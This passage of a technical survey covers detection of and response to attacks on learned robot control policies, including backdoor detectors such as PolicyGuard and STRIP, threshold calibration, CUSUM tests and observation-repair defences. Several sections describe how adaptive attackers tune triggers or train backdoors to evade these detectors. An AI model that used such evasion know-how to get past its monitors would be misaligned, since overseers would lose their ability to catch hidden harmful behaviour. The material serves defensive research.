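U(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, Z) K⁻¹ k(Z, x) + k(x, Z) K⁻¹ Σ K⁻¹ k(Z, x)

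Z stands for the representative points, and K contains the similarities between them. The first term is the uncertainty before the model has seen any data, which is 1 here. The second subtracts the information the representative points give about x, so it is large near clean data. The third adds some uncertainty back because the model has only estimated the values at those points, with remaining uncertainty Σ.

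#### Borrowed futures

Part of the Gaussian process compares whole episodes, but a running detector has only the beginning of the current one. Guo and Huang fill in the rest from clean recordings. At step 50 of a 200-step episode, PolicyGuard joins the 50 steps so far to the last 150 steps of a recorded episode and computes the variance at step 50. It repeats this with many other recordings, drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results, and averages the remaining half.

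The joins are artificial, so in Pong, for example, the ball may jump from one side of the screen to the other between steps 50 and 51. But clean and attacked steps have the same kind of join, so the joins need not bias the results towards either. Accuracy fell noticeably with fewer than 64 borrowed futures and was best with more.

#### What the theory proves

Guo and Huang prove that the variance at a clean step shrinks towards zero as the number of recordings grows, because more clean steps then lie close to it. This supports the idea that a well-trained detector will give clean steps low scores. The proof does not cover attacked steps, which could also lie close to clean ones.

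According to a second theorem, triggered steps have a higher expected variance than clean steps. But the theorem assumes that a triggered step lies farther from the representative points than a clean one, and a defender would mostly want to know whether that is true. The assumption fails if an attacker finds a trigger that keeps the policy's inputs and actions near the clean data.

Even with the assumption, the proof has a gap, because greater distance from every representative point doesn't always mean higher variance. If two representative points are 0.46γ apart and the third term of the score is ignored, a clean step 1.01γ from both has a variance of 0.62. A triggered step 1.03γ from one and 1.45γ from the other is farther from both, but its variance is only 0.48. This happens because two neighbouring points in line with a step provide more information about it than two points side by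 side. The support for PolicyGuard therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

#### Results

Guo and Huang used two kinds of trigger. In three Atari games, the trigger was a small patch of random pixels in a corner of the screen. In four contests between simulated robots, including sumo wrestling, it was a particular series of movements by the opponent. They tested each kind with both trained-in backdoors and hard-coded ones, in which a simple rule switches to a separate harmful policy. The table gives the average AUROC for PolicyGuard and two other methods, STRIP and SHINE.

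| Detector | Patch, trained in | Patch, hard-coded | Opponent's moves, trained in | Opponent's moves, hard-coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 | not tested | not tested |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.796 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.878 |

PolicyGuard's main strength is that its scores are similar in all four columns. It depends only on whether the resulting behaviour looks unusual, not on how the attacker built the backdoor. Its weakest result was 0.766, in a race between two four-legged robots, where SHINE scored 0.781.

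The attacked steps in these tests were the first four after the trigger. Guo and Huang chose them because a policy usually failed only after at least seven harmful actions in a row in an Atari game, or ten in a robot contest, so an alarm within four steps would leave some time to respond.

Against Q-Inception, a backdoor attack from 2025, PolicyGuard reached an AUROC of 0.843 in Pong. It caught 75% of the attacked steps and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. If it flagged clean steps at the same rate on a robot that takes fifty steps a second, it would raise about five false alarms every second.

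#### Attackers who know the detector

Guo and Huang also tested attackers who took PolicyGuard into account. In two of the robot contests, the attacker added noise to the policy's normal actions until their variance matched that of clean steps, then tried to train a policy to perform these actions whenever the trigger appeared. The policy did not learn the backdoor when up to 40% of the training data was poisoned. When more was poisoned, the policy learned the backdoor but played much worse without the trigger, and its triggered actions still had clearly raised variance.

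In Breakout, the attacker searched for a patch to minimize the variance, but PolicyGuard's AUROC fell only from 0.869 to 0.837. Guo and Huang suggest that the patch suited the attacker's Gaussian process and worked less well on the one fitted afterwards to the backdoored policy. They add that a triggered action changes what the policy sees next, so an attack that is well hidden at first tends to become visible.

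This order of events is realistic for a backdoor, because the attacker has to implant it before the owner receives the policy and fits a detector. An attacker who falsifies observations, however, can study the finished detector before attacking. The experiments covered only backdoors, so they do not show how PolicyGuard would perform against false observations computed while the robot is running.

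All the tests took place in games and simulators. Guo and Huang warn that real robots have noisier sensors and changing surroundings, and that nobody has checked whether the variance remains a reliable signal in those conditions. In their tests, performance dropped significantly when they added random noise above a magnitude of 0.2 to the observations.

### Repeating the query on altered inputs

STRIP, which scored best on ordinary patches in Guo and Huang's comparison, needs no model of the environment. In many backdoors, a trigger determines the policy's output almost regardless of what else is in the image. STRIP tests for this by overlaying clean images on the current one and measuring how much the output changes. The policy will probably respond differently when a clean image is mixed with images of a corridor, a kitchen and a street, whereas its response stays the same if the image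 contains a strong trigger.

Riaño and colleagues adapted STRIP to a controller that plans its movements with a world model. They mixed each camera image in equal parts with each of eight clean images and let the controller choose an action for each mixture. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of actions. STRIP gave a perfect result with the red patch, but its AUC fell to 0.72 with a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

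The faint pattern evaded STRIP because mixing halves its strength. A bright red patch is still clearly red at half strength, but a faint pattern may become too weak to control the action, so the controller starts to respond to triggered images as it does to clean ones. The small changes that attackers compute for a single image may well evade STRIP too, since their effect depends on precise pixel values.

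A similar weakness may explain why STRIP did no better than guessing once Guo and Huang had hard-coded the backdoor. They say that hard-coded backdoors defeat such defences by bypassing what the policy has learned. That explanation fits defences that search the policy for a trigger, but STRIP only examines outputs. A rule that checks for an exact pattern would probably stop detecting it once STRIP lays another image over it, and the policy would then respond normally to every mixture.

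The extra queries also slow the controller down. With eight mixtures, it has to plan nine times at every step. At fifty steps a second, each step lasts only 20 milliseconds. If one plan takes that long, nine would take 180 milliseconds. Riaño and colleagues consider this impractical for real-time control.

A defender with access to the world model's internal values can skip the planning. Riaño and colleagues did this by comparing the mixtures right after the encoder, the part that condenses the image. This version reached an AUC of 1.00 even on the faint pattern. But when they trained a new backdoor that ignored mixed images, the detector's AUC fell to 0.49, and the attacker still took over 96% of the episodes with a trigger. Using more queries also didn't help against an attacker who knew what the detector would do.

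Mixing observations is harder to justify for a policy that reads joint angles instead of images. Averaging a stride with the left foot forward and one with the right foot forward gives a posture with the feet together, and the policy's response to that posture shows little about the original two.

### Failure detectors for robot foundation models

Robot foundation models are large policies trained on data from many tasks, and vision-language-action policies are the main example. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several detectors that warn when such a policy is about to fail. These detectors target ordinary failures, such as a dropped cup, but their methods overlap with attack detection, and an owner with only black-box access to the policy may be able to use some of them.

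The main obstacle is again access to the controller's internals. *SAFECAST* (2026) extends earlier work that detects failures in several tasks from a policy's hidden representations, the numbers the policy computes internally. It adds slightly altered versions of the tasks to make the detector less sensitive to changes in the robot's surroundings. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a real-time version of a method called STAC that needs neither hidden representations nor training. Like ActProbe, this version measures how much successive plans differ over the steps they both cover.

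| Detector | Needs internal features? | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFECAST* | yes | hidden representations |
| Monitor in *Progress Probes P²* | yes | activations |
| Sentinel | no, but several possible actions at each step | agreement between the ranges of possible actions; progress on the task |
| STAC, real-time version | no | disagreement between overlapping plans |
| ActProbe | no | disagreement between plans; size of movements |

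The detectors also differ in the recordings they need. Some learn from examples of failure, which an owner may have to produce by letting the robot drop things. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) aims to monitor robots trained by imitation without using recorded failures, an aim it shares with the detectors for attacks. *ReAP* (2026) considers the robot's actions to predict risk, instead of only recognising from images that something has gone wrong.

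Even a detector trained on failures can use clean data to set the limit for a high score. *FailureSpot* computes a failure score at every step and compares it with a limit derived from successful runs held out from training. The limit varies during the task because some moments are always more uncertain than others. For a robot arm, the score may rise whenever the gripper closes on an object, even if the grasp succeeds. A fixed limit would have to be high enough to allow for these rises, so it would miss smaller signs of trouble while the arm is moving through the air.

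*FailureSpot* was developed on three tasks and tested on seven others, with AUROCs for both single steps and whole runs. The two can differ considerably. A detector that gives failed runs high scores from the first second, and successful runs low ones, separates the runs perfectly. But its single-step AUROC is poor, because its scores are already high while the robot is still doing everything right. The whole-run AUROC is enough for deciding whether to discard a finished run, but a robot that has to intervene at the right moment needs a detector that also does well on single steps.

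## Thresholds, false alarms and delay

To turn a score into an alarm, the defender has to choose a threshold. With recordings of the attack, the defender could choose the threshold that best separates attacked steps from clean ones. Most defenders have only clean recordings, so they can control the false alarm rate but not the rate of missed attacks.

### A quantile of the clean scores

The simplest way to set a threshold is to run the detector over clean recordings, sort the scores and choose a value that only a small share of them exceed. With 100,000 clean steps and a share of 0.1%, the threshold is the 101st-highest score. These recordings should be separate from the ones used for training, because a model usually fits its training data better than new data, which would make the threshold too low.

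A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds small, but the detector makes a new decision at every step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

A G1 that receives 50 observations a second completes 1,000 time steps in 20 seconds. To reduce the chance of a false alarm in that period to 1%, the owner would need a rate of about one false alarm per 100,000 steps. Only about one of the 100,000 recorded steps would score above the threshold for that rate, which is too few to set the threshold reliably.

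Steps are rarely independent, however. When a robot stumbles, its scores may stay high for several steps. If false alarms always came in bursts of ten, the same rate of 0.1% would mean one burst every 10,000 steps on average, and the chance of a false alarm in 1,000 steps would fall to about 10%. An owner who knows only the rate per step therefore can't tell how many runs will contain a false alarm.

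### Calibrating on whole runs

Conformal calibration avoids this problem by using one number per run. The owner records M clean runs and notes the highest score in each. If δ is the share of clean runs in which the owner will accept a false alarm, the threshold is the score at this position, counting from the lowest:

⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* uses this rule to calibrate its monitor. With 50 runs and δ = 10%, the result is 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th-lowest of the 50 scores. A new clean run causes a false alarm only if its highest score is among the top five of all 51 runs. If the new run is equally likely to have any rank, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%.

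The guarantee requires no knowledge of the policy, the dynamics or the distribution of the scores, but it does require the runs to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) calibrated a monitor for two-armed robots this way, using only normal runs. They point out that successive steps within a run are not exchangeable because they depend on each other, but whole runs may still be exchangeable. Pooling all the steps of 50 runs would appear to give an owner thousands of samples, but many of them would be nearly identical to their neighbours.

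The 9.8% is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the owner might have recorded. The true false-alarm rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so for any one set it could easily be 6% or 14%. The rule also needs more runs for a stricter limit, at least 9 for a limit of 10% and at least 99 for 1%.

#### How the guarantee held up on robots

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that uses conformal calibration. It scores how unfamiliar the observations are and how uncertain the policy is about what to do, and raises an alarm only if both scores exceed their thresholds. FIPER relies on the policy's internal image features, so the owner of a black-box policy couldn't use it unchanged, but the calibration works with any score.

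The FIPER experiments covered three simulated tasks and two real ones, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape. The results are averages over δ set to each whole percentage from 1% to 10%, so the average limit was 5.5%. FIPER wrongly flagged 13% of successful runs with one of the two kinds of threshold that the proof covers, and 16% with the other.

The difference probably has several causes. The tests included conditions missing from the calibration runs, such as blocks of a different size, and the proof does not cover these. Römer and colleagues also reused the calibration runs to train one of the scores, which they acknowledge the proof does not strictly allow. Finally, they had only ten calibration runs for each real task, too few for any method to guarantee a false alarm rate below one in eleven without further assumptions about the scores.

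Changed conditions can degrade detectors much more than this. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, real robots had to fold a towel that started crumpled next to an unfamiliar spatula, or wipe up a spill with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds calibrated under familiar conditions, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. The paper suggests that many of these runs were so slow or jerky that they should perhaps count as failures. But an owner who only wanted the towel folded would still consider the alarms false.

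Recalibrating under the new conditions helped, but it required successful runs under those conditions. Recalibration may also become necessary gradually, since Ward and colleagues warn that wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot can make an old threshold wrong. Not every change makes a threshold wrong, however. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones, and the scores of successful runs looked similar in both.

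#### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not misses. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, provide some evidence of how much accuracy an owner loses by setting the threshold without examples of failure. Their detector tracks objects in camera images and compares their movements with successful demonstrations, so it needs nothing from inside the policy. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, their better method scored 0.75 on one set of tasks and 0.72 on another with the best possible threshold, chosen afterwards using labelled failures. With a threshold calibrated on successful demonstrations alone, it scored 0.68 and 0.64. The loss was modest, but these were ordinary failures such as picking up the wrong object, and an attacker may choose changes that keep the detector's score just below the threshold.

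### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it catches most attacks. On Pong, for example, Guo and Huang's PolicyGuard flagged 75.3% of attacked steps and 10.1% of clean ones. At that rate, a clean episode of 200 steps would produce about 20 false alarms.

Now suppose an attacker interferes with 1% of all steps. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are attacked and 9,900 are clean:

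true alarms: 0.753 × 100 ≈ 75

false alarms: 0.101 × 9,900 ≈ 1,000

Only 75 of the 1,075 alarms, or 7%, are true. If the attacker interferes with one step in 10,000, the share falls below 0.1%. Guo and Huang drew their test steps evenly from clean and backdoored policies. If half of the steps are attacked, 88% of the alarms are true, with the same detector and threshold. PolicyGuard's AUROC doesn't reflect this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

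If 1% of steps are attacked and PolicyGuard catches 75% of them, it would have to flag fewer than 0.8% of clean steps for half of its alarms to be true. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. Combining evidence from several steps may work better, since an attack often lasts for a while, whereas many false alarms come from a single odd reading.

### The cumulative-sum test

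The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up moderately high scores until they amount to convincing evidence. If zₜ is the detector's score at step t, the running sum is:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The test raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h. It subtracts the constant k at every step, so the sum falls back towards zero when scores are ordinary, and a long clean run doesn't build up to an alarm. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a version in which the sum resets to zero after each alarm.

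With k = 1.5 and h = 3, a steady score of 2.5 adds 1 to the sum at every step, so the sum exceeds h and triggers an alarm at the fourth step. A steady score of 1.6 adds only 0.1 per step and triggers an alarm at the 31st. A steady score of 1.4 never triggers one, because the sum stays at zero. The choice of k determines the smallest lasting change the test can detect, and h determines how much evidence must accumulate before an alarm.

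In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) used these settings in the Atari game Freeway, with a score based on how much each image differed from the previous one. The test detected all four attacks that could change each pixel by up to 15/255 of the brightness range, but only one of three attacks limited to 1/255. Sun and colleagues do not report how often the test raised false alarms or how long it took to detect an attack, so it is unclear whether these settings would be practical.

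*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) shows how to calculate the threshold h for a chosen false-alarm rate, but this requires equations for the system and its noise. An owner without them can run the test over clean recordings, note the highest value of S in each run, and choose h by the conformal rule. The constant k must be higher than the average clean score, or S will keep climbing even without an attack.

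### False alarms against delay

A lower threshold gives an earlier alarm but also more false ones, as *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) explains. The cumulative-sum test shows how steep this trade can be. Suppose clean scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and an attack raises the mean to 2.5. With k = 1.5 and 50 steps a second, a standard approximation gives:

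| h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 seconds | 4 steps (0.08 seconds) |
| 6 | 51 seconds | 7 steps (0.14 seconds) |
| 10 | 47 minutes | 11 steps (0.22 seconds) |
| 14 | 43 hours | 15 steps (0.30 seconds) |

Raising h by 1 delays detection by about one step but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. Real scores are less regular, however. A stumble that produced three scores of 7 in a row would bring the sum to 16.5 and set off even the last of these tests, so an owner has to check the false-alarm rate on recordings.

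A threshold on single scores does much worse against this attack. The threshold would have to be about 4.4 to give one false alarm every 51 seconds. The score of an attacked step would exceed that only 3% of the time, so detection would take 32 steps on average instead of 7. But a single-score threshold is better at catching brief attacks. One score of 5 would exceed it immediately but add only 3.5 to the cumulative sum. This matters for detectors that predict the next observation, because a constant error in a sensor may produce a high score only when it first appears. An owner could run both tests, but would then get false alarms from both.

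Römer and colleagues' experiments show a similar trade-off on robots. With the two thresholds that their proof covers, FIPER caught 59% and 72% of failures, on average almost halfway through the time allowed for the task. They also tried setting the threshold at a separate quantile for each moment of a run, which gives a successful run many chances to exceed it. This caught 91% of failures and raised the alarm after 30% of the allowed time, but it flagged 35% of successful runs. When either score alone could trigger the alarm, the same threshold caught every failure after 2% of the allowed time, but it flagged 95% of successful runs.

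#### Misleading measures of delay

Published detection times can be hard to interpret. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) divides the time of the first alarm by the length of the task's longest run and averages the result over correctly flagged failures. It warns that a detector can get a low figure without being useful, for example by raising an alarm at the start of every run.

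Römer and colleagues therefore propose a measure that combines accuracy with speed. Let TPR be the share of failed runs that the detector flags, TNR the share of successful runs that it leaves alone, and DT the average detection time as a fraction of the time allowed. The measure is:

½ × [TPR × (1 − DT) + TNR]

A detector that flags every run immediately scores 0.5. So does one that classifies every run correctly but only at the very end.

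Late alarms can make a detector look better than it is. The original version of STAC adds up the disagreement between plans over the whole run without subtracting anything. Römer and colleagues concluded that such totals identify failures mainly because failed runs last longer. In the simulations of *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished, so a simple time limit could give much the same warning.

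#### The time available

An owner who wants to prevent damage should compare the detection delay with the time left for a response to work, rather than with the length of the task. Suppose a false tilt reading would make a G1 hit the ground after 0.6 seconds, and a balancing policy can save the robot only if it takes over at least 0.4 seconds before impact. The detector then has 0.2 seconds, or ten steps. In the table, the test with h = 6 is fast enough on average, but the test with h = 10 is not. Even with h = 6, some attacks will take longer than average to detect, so the owner should look at the slowest detections as well as the average.

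Smoothing a score can also use up this time. To reduce the effect of brief spikes, Ward and colleagues average each score with the 49 before it, giving the latest ones the most weight. At 50 steps a second, their window would cover one second, and a sudden attack would take part of that second to show its full effect on the average.

### How the response sets the tolerable rate

An owner can work out whether a false-alarm rate is acceptable for a particular response. Let p be the share of alarms that are true, B the average loss that responding to a true alarm prevents, and C the average cost of responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile on average if:

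p × B > (1 − p) × C

If only 7% of alarms are true, as with PolicyGuard, responding to them is worthwhile only when the response to a true alarm prevents at least 13 times the loss that the response to a false one causes. A mild correction, such as moving a suspicious reading slightly towards its predicted value, may easily meet this condition. In Xiong and colleagues' 2022 experiments, for instance, frequent false alarms reduced reward only slightly.

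A detector that triggers an emergency stop must raise very few false alarms. A warehouse robot that works 40 hours a week and takes 50 steps a second takes 7.2 million steps a week. If its owner can accept one false stop a week, the detector can wrongly flag only about one step in seven million. At PolicyGuard's rate on Pong, it would raise more than 700,000 false alarms a week. Even checking that a detector meets the limit takes a lot of data. If the owner treats each hour as one run, one false stop in 40 runs is a rate of 2.5%, and the conformal rule needs at least 39 clean hours to guarantee that rate.

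The owner can use the same score for both responses, with a separate threshold for each. With the figures in the table, h = 3 could trigger a mild correction, with a false alarm every 2.4 seconds, and h = 14 could trigger a stop, with a false alarm about once in 43 hours. The stop would come 11 steps, or 0.22 seconds, after the correction. If the correction can't keep the robot safe for that long, the owner has to lower the second threshold and accept more false stops, or find a response less disruptive than stopping.

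## What to do after an alarm

After an alarm, the owner can correct the observation before it reaches the policy, replace the policy's action, or slow the robot to a stop. A response that protects the robot from one attack can make another worse, so the right choice depends on what caused the alarm and how much time is left.

### Repairing the observation

Xiong and colleagues' 2022 defence repairs observations and leaves the policy unchanged. It consists of two neural networks of the same design, a detector and a denoiser. The detector checks whether the latest observation fits the motion so far. If it doesn't, the denoiser estimates the true observation, and the policy receives this estimate instead.

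#### A network that rebuilds normal motion

Both networks are recurrent variational autoencoders. An autoencoder converts its input into a list of numbers, the code, and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a variational autoencoder, the first half of the network computes a mean and a spread for each number in the code and draws the number at random from that distribution, and the second half rebuilds the observation. A recurrent network keeps information about earlier observations from one step to the next.

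Training maximises:

E[log p(oₜ | zₜ, m)] − KL(q(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ))

Here zₜ is the code and m is the memory. The first term is large when the rebuilt observation is close to the real one. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises codes that are far from the network's prior distribution. Many variational autoencoders use the same prior at every moment. Xiong and colleagues let the prior's mean vary with the observations, so a code that is normal early in a stride can count as unusual later.

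They trained the detector only on clean recordings, so it rebuilds normal motion well and other motion badly. Its score is the largest error in any single reading:

scoreₜ = ‖oₜ − o′ₜ‖∞

Suppose a robot reports a forward tilt of 0.020, a sideways tilt of −0.010 and a rotation of 0.100, and the network reconstructs them as 0.022, −0.011 and 0.104. The score is the largest difference, 0.004. If an attacker raises the reported forward tilt to 0.070 and the network reconstructs it as 0.030, the score rises to 0.040, which exceeds a threshold of 0.020 and triggers an alarm.

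The detector needs a lot of recordings. Xiong and colleagues used ten million observations for each of the three simpler robots and twenty million for each of the other two. At 50 observations a second, a G1 would have to move for 56 hours to collect ten million observations, or 111 hours to collect twenty million.

The paper sets the threshold by first bringing the miss rate close to zero and then reducing false alarms as far as possible. This requires examples of attacks, which an owner with only clean recordings doesn't have. The detectors classified 95 to 99% of observations correctly on clean runs and missed at most 8% of attacked observations. The paper's text puts the miss rate below 4% in nearly all cases, but its results include rates of 5%, 7% and 8%.

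#### Learning to undo an attack

The denoiser learns from pairs of false and true observations. Xiong and colleagues made these pairs by falsifying stored recordings with two attacks. The "opposite attack" looks for the permitted change that moves the policy's action furthest from its normal one, and the "Q-function attack" looks for the change that leads to the least valuable action:

opposite attack: choose ô to maximise ‖π_o(o) − π_o(ô)‖

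Q-function attack: choose ô to minimise Q(o, π_o(ô))

In both cases, ô must lie within ε of the true observation o. The Q-function gives the action's value in the robot's true situation, although the policy selected the action for the false one.

The denoiser then learns to turn the false observations back into the true ones. It also trains on clean observations, because false alarms will send it some. An optional loss term penalises any difference between the policy's actions with and without the attack, which focuses training on the readings that affect what the robot does.

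The attacks and the extra term require the policy network's gradients. If the policy has 384 inputs, estimating its gradients by queries once for each of ten million recorded observations would take 3.84 billion queries.

The falsified recordings also lack the awkward positions a robot reaches after several seconds of misleading observations, because the attack changed only the stored numbers and the recordings still describe a robot that is moving normally. When a robot is in such a position, the denoiser may produce an estimate that looks too normal.

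#### Results on five robots

Xiong and colleagues tested the defence on five robots in the simulator MuJoCo, with two policies for each. One policy, trained with TD3, always returns the same action for the same observation. The other, trained with PPO, chooses actions partly at random. The perturbation budget ranged from 0.075 to 0.15.

They tested the two attacks used in training and two that the denoiser had never seen. In the "optimal attack", the attacker uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy to choose the most harmful false observations. In the "enchanting attack", a planner works out a harmful series of actions, and the attacker looks for observations that make the policy carry it out. All four attackers struck only when a value network predicted low future reward, for example because the robot was already close to falling.

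| Robot and policy | Reward without attack or defence | Opposite attack, undefended | Opposite attack, defended | Lowest defended reward in the four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,607 | 390 | 2,219 | 2,219 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,206 | 271 | 2,615 | 2,615 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4,719 | 751 | 4,005 | 4,005 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,007 | 241 | 1,785 | 1,393 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,790 | 1,770 | 8,946 | 8,174 |
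| HalfCheetah, PPO | 8,069 | 1,072 | 6,115 | 3,765 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5,805 | 603 | 3,516 | 2,137 |
| Ant, PPO | 5,698 | −351 | 5,404 | 1,042 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5,531 | 431 | 4,849 | 4,042 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,568 | 531 | 3,161 | 1,695 |

The defence raised the reward in all 40 combinations of policy and attack. For the TD3 policy on Hopper, it raised the reward under the opposite attack from 390 to 2,219, which is 62% of the reward without an attack. But in eight of the 40 combinations, the defended policy still earned less than half its normal reward.

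The PPO policy on Ant had the worst result, even though the detector missed almost none of the attacks on it. The denoiser's average error was 0.023 under the opposite attack and 0.024 under the Q-function attack, but the policy scored 5,404 under the first and only 1,042 under the second. The average error can therefore be small even when the denoiser is wrong about the few readings or moments that matter most.

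This fits a theorem in the paper's appendix, which bounds the loss of return by a constant times the denoiser's largest error, but the experiments report only the average error. The constant also depends on how sharply the policy's action can change with its input, which the owner of a black-box policy can't calculate from its weights.

Under the most damaging attack, the repaired TD3 policies received more reward than policies trained with ATLA, the adversarial retraining method, for four of the five robots. The repaired PPO policies did so for only one. The TD3 policies also received more reward than the PPO policies when there was no attack, so some of their advantage probably came from the policies rather than the repair.

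#### An attacker who knows about the repair

Xiong and colleagues also tested attackers with full access to the detector and the denoiser. These attackers targeted the denoiser and the policy as a single network while also trying to fool the detector. The worst loss was 28% of the defended reward, for the TD3 policy on Ant under the opposite attack. That would reduce the reward from 3,516 to about 2,530.

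The result is less reassuring than it looks. An attacker who knows about a defence can always fall back on the old attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack shouldn't do worse than the original. Yet the reward went up in 23 of the 40 tests. For the TD3 policy on Hopper, it rose by 63% under the opposite attack, enough to restore the normal reward. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the random codes make the attacker's calculation harder and that fooling two networks at once is difficult, but an attacker could average over many random codes.

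The attack's objective may also have weakened the attack. In the appendix's formulas, the attacker maximises the distance between the detector's reconstruction and the true observation. The alarm depends on the distance between the reconstruction and the received observation, so this objective doesn't reliably prevent an alarm. The 28% is best read as the worst loss that these attacks caused, and a better attack could cause a larger one.

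#### Repair with diffusion models

A more recent method doesn't need the policy network to train the repair function. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, use a diffusion model, a network that removes random noise in small steps. During training, they add Gaussian noise n to a recorded state s:

s̃ = √α × s + √(1 − α) × n

The network learns to predict n from the noisy state, the previous action and the earlier states. Rearranging the formula with this prediction gives an estimate of s. If α = 0.99, a received value of 0.56 and a predicted noise of 0.6 give an estimate of about 0.50. In operation, the model treats the received observation as a noisy state and removes the noise over several steps. Yang and Xu run this process 50 times in parallel and average the results, because a single run might end in an unrealistic state.

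Since the noise is random, the owner of a black-box policy needs only clean recordings of observations and actions to use Yang and Xu's method. They report that it made existing policies considerably more robust to both random noise and computed attacks. The method repairs every observation, but an owner could combine it with a detector so that clean observations usually reach the policy unchanged.

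The model can also fill in missing readings. It keeps the readings it has, starts the missing ones from pure noise, and denoises them until they fit the rest. If an alarm shows which sensor is at fault, the owner can discard that reading instead of trying to correct it.

The method is harder to use on a running robot. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) notes that users must set the number of denoising steps by hand to suit the type and size of the noise, which a defender doesn't know before an attack. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) found that running time also grew with the number of steps. Its diffusion model brought attacked observations closer to the true ones at all three perturbation budgets tested, but the full defence also trains a new, more cautious policy, which an owner with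 a frozen policy cannot do.

Both of these diffusion defences are much less effective when the false observation looks realistic. Sun and colleagues used false images designed to fit the preceding frames to attack a Pong policy protected by DMBP. Its score fell to between −14 and −21, compared with 21 for an unattacked policy.

#### Why long attacks are harder to repair

A repair function has to decide how far to trust the received reading and how far to trust its own prediction. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

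rₜ = (1 − K) × prediction + K × received reading

Suppose an attacker adds a constant δ to every reading, and each prediction carries over the error of the previous estimate. The error of the estimate after t steps is then:

eₜ = δ × (1 − (1 − K)ᵗ)

With K = 0.1, the estimate contains about half of the attacker's change after seven steps and 90% of it after 22. On a robot that receives 50 observations a second, 22 steps take less than half a second.

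Setting K to zero keeps the false reading out, but the estimate then depends entirely on a chain of predictions. If each prediction of a tilt adds an independent error of about 0.002 radians, the typical error is 0.02 radians after 100 steps and 0.045 after 500 steps, or ten seconds. By then, the repair function's estimate may be about as wrong as the reading from a sensor that an attacker has shifted by 0.05 radians. The errors can grow even faster on an unstable robot.

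Yang and Xu address part of this problem in training. A diffusion model normally trains on true histories, but in operation it relies on its own earlier estimates, which contain errors that were absent from training. They therefore let their model, DMBP, repair several steps in a row during training and count the errors at every step. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* still found that DMBP depends on true initial states and underperforms without them. The paper's method forecasts the states separately, uses the forecasts to estimate any constant shift in the readings, and subtracts this shift before DMBP removes the remaining noise.

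### Replacing the action

The owner can also override the policy's actions instead of correcting its inputs. Xiong and colleagues' 2020 shield takes this approach, using a separately trained recovery policy. They cite Havens, Jiang and Sarkar's *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (2018) as an earlier defence that switches between policies.

Simplex also switches to a backup controller. Black-Box Simplex, the version by Mehmood and colleagues that checks commands during operation, stores a series of backup commands. Before it carries out a new command from the main controller, it works out where that command could lead if the backup commands followed. It carries out the new command only if every possible outcome is safe, and otherwise uses the series it checked one step earlier.

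This check needs limits on what the environment can do, but no knowledge of how either controller works. For the water tank, one such limit is the maximum inflow. For a humanoid, the check would need limits on where the body could move during the next second or so. An owner could estimate these limits with a simulator, but the safety proof would then hold only if the simulator's errors stayed within known bounds.

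#### Learning an automaton

Dynamic shielding, a method by Waga and colleagues, learns the missing model from experience. The model is an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for how inputs lead from one state to another. The inputs include the controller's actions and the observable behaviour of the environment, such as the tank's inflow and outflow.

The algorithm first treats every recorded history as a separate state. It then merges histories that seem to have the same future. For example, it might merge two histories of the tank that both ended with the water at the same level. If opening the valve after the first history once caused an overflow, the shield will also block opening it after the second, even though nobody has tried it there. Merging too many histories would block safe actions, so Waga and colleagues merge two only if the records that follow them share a long enough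 sequence.

The shield allows an action if, according to the automaton, the controller can remain safe whatever the environment does next. In all seven tasks tested, training with the shield produced fewer episodes with undesired behaviour than two other methods. In a car-racing game, the number was about 77% lower than without a shield, but in a small grid world with two robots it fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. After training, the grid-world controllers trained with a shield completed 73% of episodes without undesired behaviour, compared with 80% for those trained without one.

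These results come from controllers that were still learning. An owner could build the automaton for a finished policy from simulated runs, but the shield would still be a poor response to attacks. It treats untried actions as safe because a learning controller needs to explore. An attack tends to bring the robot into situations where few actions have been tried, and there the shield would allow almost any action.

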